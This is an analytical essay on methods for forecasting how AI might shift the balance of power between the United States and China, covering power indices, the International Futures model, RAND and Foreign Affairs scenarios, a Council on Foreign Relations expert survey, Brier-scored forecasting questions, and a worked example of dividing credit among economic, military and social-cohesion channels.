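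The lists are least consistent about social cohesion. Kahl and Mitre include it in the economic race, where they worry about mass unemployment in the United States. They also note that Beijing sees automation as an answer to its ageing workforce. Automation could therefore help China cope with ageing while putting Americans out of work. A single score for the economic race would hide this difference, as well as the possibility that a country leads in adopting AI and becomes more divided because of it.

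CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society so that cohesion does not deteriorate. Social cohesion fits best under downstream political effects, although "downstream" suggests that these effects follow from the other mechanisms. Suppose AI raises output but also puts many people out of work, and their anger makes the country harder to govern. An analyst can count both the output and the anger, because they are separate effects of AI.

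CNAS's entry for influence abroad covers information, while Kahl and Mitre's covers whose chips, data centres and technical standards other countries use. They quote David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, as saying he would consider it a win if 80 percent of the world used American technology. Some of the benefit would be export income, which belongs under growth, and the rest would be leverage over customers who can't easily switch.

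A shorter list from OpenAI has three headings: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and states' ability to understand and adapt to a changing environment. Decision support fits well under the last heading, but social cohesion has no obvious place. Kahl and Mitre combine decision support with autonomous weapons, and CNAS has no entry for it.

### Models of national power

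Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, used a computer model called International Futures to forecast the power of 186 countries. The model links population, economic growth and government budgets, so that an ageing population, for example, affects both output and tax revenue. The researchers fed its results into their own index of power, called DiME (for diplomacy, military and economy):

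power = 0.2 × (D + M + N + E + T)

Each letter is a country's percentage of a world total. D is diplomatic representation, M is military spending, N is the logarithm of the number of nuclear weapons plus one, E is Beckley's measure of GDP multiplied by GDP per head, and T is trade. The logarithm reduces the effect of differences in stockpile size, so in the forecast for the 2050s an American stockpile nine times as large as China's counts for only about 1.4 times as much.

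In the central forecast, China's share of world power rises from 8.5 percent in 2021 to 13.9 percent in 2040 and 15.6 percent in 2050. America's share falls from 18.2 percent to 14.7 percent in 2040 and 13.5 percent in 2050, so China moves ahead in the early 2040s. The team ran 28 alternative forecasts that raised or lowered growth, military spending, trade, fertility, nuclear weapons and embassies, separately and all together. China passed the United States before 2060 in 26 of the 29 forecasts, and the article calls the change extremely likely.

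Changes in growth affected the forecast far more than changes in fertility, trade or military spending, which had small effects. Lowering China's growth by 1.37 percentage points a year cut its share of world power by 5.7 points by 2060, which was enough to keep it behind the United States. China passed the United States in only five of the eight alternatives that changed growth, either alone or with everything else. Another four alternatives changed only the number of embassies, which had no effect on either country's score, so they had to produce the same result as the central forecast. For these reasons, the fact that China passed the United States in 26 of the 29 alternatives should not be read as a 90 percent probability.

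The model has no variable for AI. It calculates productivity from human development, knowledge, governance and infrastructure, so a forecaster has to add AI by changing something else. This is easy for the economic channel, where the forecaster can raise growth directly. Raising American growth by 0.81 points a year added 3 points to America's share of power by 2060. If the effect is proportional, an AI boom that added a full point a year to American growth and nothing to China's would add about 3.7 points, leaving the two countries almost level in 2060.

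The military channel is much harder to add to a forecast. Raising American military spending by 0.64 percent of GDP added only 0.3 points to the country's share by 2060. Like most of the measures compared earlier, DiME doesn't count improvements in weapon accuracy, so the finding that growth matters most depends partly on what the index measures. The index also leaves out social cohesion, though cohesion could affect the result through growth.

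The model's central forecast was that the American economy would grow by 1.1 percent a year in the 2020s and China's by 5.7 percent. From 2020 to 2025, American growth averaged more than 2 percent a year despite the pandemic recession, and China's averaged about 5 percent by official figures. The American economy would now have to shrink over the rest of the decade to match the forecast. Both errors made China's rise look faster than it has been. But the model also omits American estimates of China's recent nuclear build-up, and Moyer and colleagues expect that including them would raise China's share modestly.

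One of their claims also conflicts with their figures. They expect China alone to become more powerful than all of NATO before mid-century, but they put China only 2.1 points ahead of the United States in 2050. Under their formula, British and French nuclear weapons alone should add more than that to NATO's total.

The Institute for Security Studies' *Global Power Shifts* reports a later run of the same model, with four futures that range from sustainable cooperation to a series of wars. China doesn't pass the United States on the DiME index before mid-century in any of them. China's slower rise since 2020 probably explains part of the change from the earlier run, though the new scenarios also differ in other ways.

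In the same run, the result differs on the Global Power Index, which includes technology, alliances and the working-age population above the poverty line, with weights set by experts. On that index, China passes the United States in 2035 in the world of wars, around 2037 in a divided world and in 2040 in the two more cooperative futures. On a third index, which measures how much influence countries have over one another through trade, aid, arms and diplomacy, the United States stays ahead until at least 2050. The choice of index therefore changes the date by ten years or more, compared with only five for going from cooperation to repeated wars.

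The forecast still does not include AI as a factor. The Institute for Security Studies calls generative AI perhaps the least predictable structural factor and discusses it alongside other possible disruptions, such as the collapse of a great power. The model does track investment in information technology, so new data centres could raise a country's score. Using those data centres more effectively would not raise that part of the score, although any gain in output would eventually appear in GDP.

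International Futures is most useful for estimating what relative power might be if AI has no large effect. It also requires forecasters to state their assumptions as numbers, which revealed the errors in its growth rates.

### Scenarios

Scenarios can include changes that no historical data would suggest. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, wrote eight scenarios for RAND. They drafted these from published research and industry statements, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former officials. They chose scenarios for the size of their consequences, even when the scenarios were unlikely.

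| Who develops AGI | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The columns compare each side's power with its position before AGI. Cold War 2 ends in rough parity, but it counts as a gain for America's adversaries because AI has eliminated the economic and military edge the United States had before.

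In the coalition-of-democracies scenario, American firms and government agencies adopt AGI quickly, defensive weapons keep pace with offensive ones, and the allies deny chips to their rivals. Because these happen together, a reader can't tell how much each contributes to the outcome. If attackers gained an advantage over defenders, growth might or might not still put the United States ahead. To separate the channels, an analyst would have to rewrite the scenario several times, changing one assumption in each version.

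RAND presents each scenario with the assumptions behind it. In the coalition scenario, Pavel and colleagues assume that a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage, though they admit that this is uncertain. A country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit. They also assume that developers can keep AGI under control. Because these assumptions are stated, a government could watch for signs that either was failing without accepting the rest of the scenario.

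The table has no column for an outcome in which AGI strengthens the United States and China about equally relative to everyone else. RAND's team includes this in the first two outcomes because it expects that one side would usually gain more. The omission is significant for a forecast of relative power, because roughly equal gains might hardly change the balance between the two countries.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also describe eight possible worlds, in a Foreign Affairs essay that Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints. They get to eight by combining the answers to three questions:

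- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", with great strength in some areas and weakness in others?
- Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and copying it?

These questions concern what happens before any of the channels begins to work. The answers suggest very different policies. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might consider a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If copying is easy, a secret national project would achieve little, and the essay puts more weight on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. (How easily rivals can copy also decides much of the outcome in Sytsma's model.)

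Sullivan and Feldman suggest assigning probabilities to the answers. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of superintelligence at 40 percent, that copying is hard at 50 percent and that China races at 60 percent. If the three were independent, the world in which a Manhattan Project might be warranted would have a probability of 12 percent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). But as Sullivan and Feldman recognise, China's choice depends partly on how fast AI is advancing and how hard it is to catch up. If China would race 90 percent of the time when a lead was both possible and hard to copy, the figure would rise to 18 percent. The probability of the world in which the United States stands alone at the frontier would fall from 8 percent to 2 percent.

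China's current behaviour doesn't clearly fit either answer. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* points out that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about AGI despite China's emphasis on adoption. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing. A forecast that allows only "racing" or "not racing" could miss such a gradual change.

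CNAS organises its own analysis by time. It considers what each government would have to decide while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both have it. It acknowledges that these phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. A government might then spend months in one phase while believing it was in another.

Role-playing exercises can also show how people might react to a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants face a national crisis caused by AI and discuss it with a simulated national security adviser. Such exercises may reveal disagreements that an author writing alone would miss, but participants know that bad choices will have no real consequences.

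Most scenarios have no track record because they give no probabilities, and RAND's team says its futures aren't predictions. Scenarios with dates are easier to check. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a "Plateau" scenario in which models still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks in 2026. But in mid-2026 Anthropic warned that AI models could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Progress hasn't followed this scenario, though it could still level off later.

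### Surveys of experts

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and a network of foreign policy institutes between April and June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. About 84 percent of respondents were based in North America and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey shows very little about how Chinese experts see the rivalry.

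Respondents predicted how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, using a scale from 0 to 100 with two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. About 46 percent leaned towards concentration and 54 percent towards diffusion. Most chose one end or the other, and only 10 percent answered between 40 and 60. The average would probably be a number near the middle that few of the experts believed, so a forecaster would do better to prepare for both outcomes.

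The small majority for diffusion also depends on who replied. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, but only 32 percent of those aged 65 or older did, and the older group was the largest. If the three main age groups had counted equally, 49 percent would have expected concentration. Even a much larger majority wouldn't show that diffusion is much more likely than concentration. If every expert gave diffusion a 55 percent chance, all of them would lean towards it while considering it only slightly more likely than not.

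The number of actors that can build the best AI doesn't determine their relative power. If only the United States and China can build it, capabilities are highly concentrated, but neither country necessarily has an advantage over the other. If the ability spreads to dozens of actors, both countries' leads could narrow.

The survey asked about several channels separately. On economic growth, a little more than half of respondents expected productivity gains to go mainly to a few people in the most developed economies. On military uses, respondents thought AI's risks made great-power conflict more likely, because of lost control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. On social cohesion, only 5 percent thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI, and the main concerns included job losses and democratic backsliding.

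These answers are hard to combine. The economic question covers who gets the gains, but not how large they will be or whether America will gain more than China. The military question is about the risk of war, not who would win. A person could agree with the majority on both questions and still expect the balance of power to shift toward either country.

Brandt and Segal also asked how particular events would change the respondents' views. More than 60 percent expected concentration to increase if a government nationalised a leading AI company, and more than 60 percent expected the same after a serious accident. For a US-China conflict, the figure was 53 percent. More than 65 percent expected the release of a major open model to spread capabilities. These answers help an analyst decide which events to watch, but they give only the direction of each effect. A forecast would also need to estimate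 how likely each event is and how large its effect would be.

Nobody can score the main predictions until 2035. The Council chose respondents for their knowledge of the field rather than for the accuracy of their earlier forecasts. A follow-up survey could add questions whose answers will be known within a year, and analysts could then give more weight to the respondents who did well on them.

### Questions that someone can score

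In 2020, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology began a crowd-forecasting project called Foretell, which tried to connect large questions with small ones. An analyst starts with a question too vague to score, such as whether AI will shift power towards China, then lists developments that would point one way or the other and finds a published statistic to track each. Many people forecast those statistics, and the analyst combines the forecasts, giving more weight to the developments that seem most informative.

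For the channels of AI and national power, the questions might look like this:

| Channel | Question | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | What share of American firms will tell the Census Bureau in October 2030 that they use AI? | 24.6 percent |
| Social cohesion | What share of American adults will tell AP-NORC in 2030 that AI is developing too fast? | 64 percent |
| Weapons and operations | Will the US Autonomous Warfare Command be operating by 1 October 2027? | Planned |
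| Catching up | How many days behind the best closed model will China's best open model be at the end of 2028? | 93 days |
| Advice to leaders | No good public measure | None |

The last row shows a weakness of the method, which is that forecasters tend to ask about things that are already measured. Governments conceal how they use AI in decisions, so questions based on public data would leave out that channel even if it was important. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, which would at least provide better data on the technology.

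Forecasters can measure their accuracy with a Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. One score is little evidence of skill, but scores over a hundred questions show whose forecasts to take seriously. In the tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded in the 2010s, the best volunteers did well on political questions, most of which closed within about a year. Those results are much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast the balance of power in 2040.

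An accurate answer to a small question may also say little about the large one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will increase America's relative power through growth. If it does, there is a 70 percent chance that more than half of American firms will use AI by 2030. If it doesn't, the chance is still 50 percent, since firms may adopt tools that bring small gains or Chinese firms may adopt theirs just as fast. Learning for certain that more than half of American firms used AI would raise the analyst's estimate only from 50 to 58 percent:

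0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58

A comparable question about Chinese firms would be more useful than a better forecast of the American figure, but China's official measure of AI use counts something different from the American one.

AI's effect on the chance of war between the United States and China is even harder to isolate. The outbreak of a war would be easy to observe, but it wouldn't show whether AI had made the war more likely. Forecasters could estimate the chance of war separately for a future in which both armed forces use AI heavily and one in which they don't. The difference between the estimates wouldn't reflect AI's effect alone, because governments that expect a war are also more likely to buy military AI.

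Brier scores would be almost useless for an event as rare as war. Suppose the true chance of war is 1 percent a year, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 3 percent. Their expected scores differ by only 0.0004 a year (0.02 squared), so nobody could tell from their records who was right. The difference still matters a great deal, because over 15 years a 1 percent annual risk adds up to about 14 percent and a 3 percent risk to about 37 percent. Questions about military exercises, arms sales or broken-off talks would produce more evidence, but analysts would again have to work out how closely each one is linked to the risk of war.

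### Switching the channels on and off

Whichever method supplies the estimates, an analyst must still decide how much of a change to attribute to each channel. One way is to forecast the same year several times, including different channels each time. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Countries A and B would have equal output and equal military strength in 2040 if AI had no effect on either. Suppose AI in the economy raises A's output by 32 percent and B's by 10 percent, so A's becomes 1.2 times B's. Both countries spend 3 percent of GDP on their forces. AI in the military makes A's forces 56 percent more effective and B's 20 percent, which gives A an advantage of 1.3 to 1. The forecast measures A's military strength relative to B's:

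| AI in the economy | AI in the military | A's strength relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1.00 |
| On | Off | 1.20 |
| Off | On | 1.30 |
| On | On | 1.65 |

Each switch applies to both countries. An analyst who gave AI only to A would forecast A's absolute gain and greatly overstate its advantage.

The two channels produce more together than separately. Growth alone adds 0.20 to A's relative strength and military AI alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.65. The remaining 0.15 is the interaction:

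1.65 − 1.20 − 1.30 + 1.00 = 0.15

Part of the interaction is simple multiplication. A has more forces because it is richer, and AI improves all of them, so the ratio would be 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 even if neither channel affected the other. This accounts for 0.06 of the interaction. The other 0.09 comes from the assumption that A's larger AI industry supplies its armed forces with more computing power and engineers, which makes their AI work better.

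The interaction belongs to neither channel alone, so the credit each one gets depends on which the analyst switches on first:

| Order | Credit to growth | Credit to military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Military AI first | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two | 0.275 | 0.375 |

Military AI seems more than twice as important as growth if growth is counted first, but growth seems slightly more important if military AI is counted first. Both calculations are correct, and they describe the same forecast. Economists call a channel's average contribution across all possible orders its Shapley value. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit when there is no reason to prefer one order, but it only splits the interaction between the channels and doesn't help explain what causes it.

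Sometimes the question determines the order in which analysts add the channels. A defence minister who takes the economy as given wants to know what military AI would add, so growth should come first. Military uses should come first for a finance minister whose armed forces have already adopted AI and who wants to know what growth would add.

The row with only military AI switched on is plausible, even though armed forces get much of their AI from commercial companies. Switching growth "off" means that AI brings no net gain in output, and a country can have AI companies without that gain. Ukraine's forces, for example, were widely using AI-guided drones when economists could hardly find any effect of AI in productivity statistics.

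Social cohesion can be a third switch. Suppose AI costs so many people in A their jobs that voters insist on more social spending, and the military's share of GDP falls from 3 to 2.5 percent. A's relative strength then drops from 1.65 to about 1.38. With the other two channels off, the same cut would lower it only from 1.00 to 0.83. The loss is larger with them on because the cut applies to a larger output and better weapons. Three channels give eight combinations to forecast and six possible orders for switching them on, and the number of calculations grows quickly as an analyst adds channels.

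The division of credit matters less when the estimates are very uncertain. An example that leaves out cohesion and the help A's AI industry gives its forces could put A's advantage from growth between 1.1 and 1.3, and its advantage from military AI between 0.8 and 1.8. Multiplying the two gives A a relative strength in 2040 of between 0.88 and 2.34. If economists established that the growth figure was 1.2, the range would still run from 0.96 to 2.16, and A might be the weaker side. If tests and wartime evidence established that the military figure was 1.3, the range would shrink to between 1.43 and 1.69. In this example, A's government would learn much more from studying its weapons than from improving its growth forecast.
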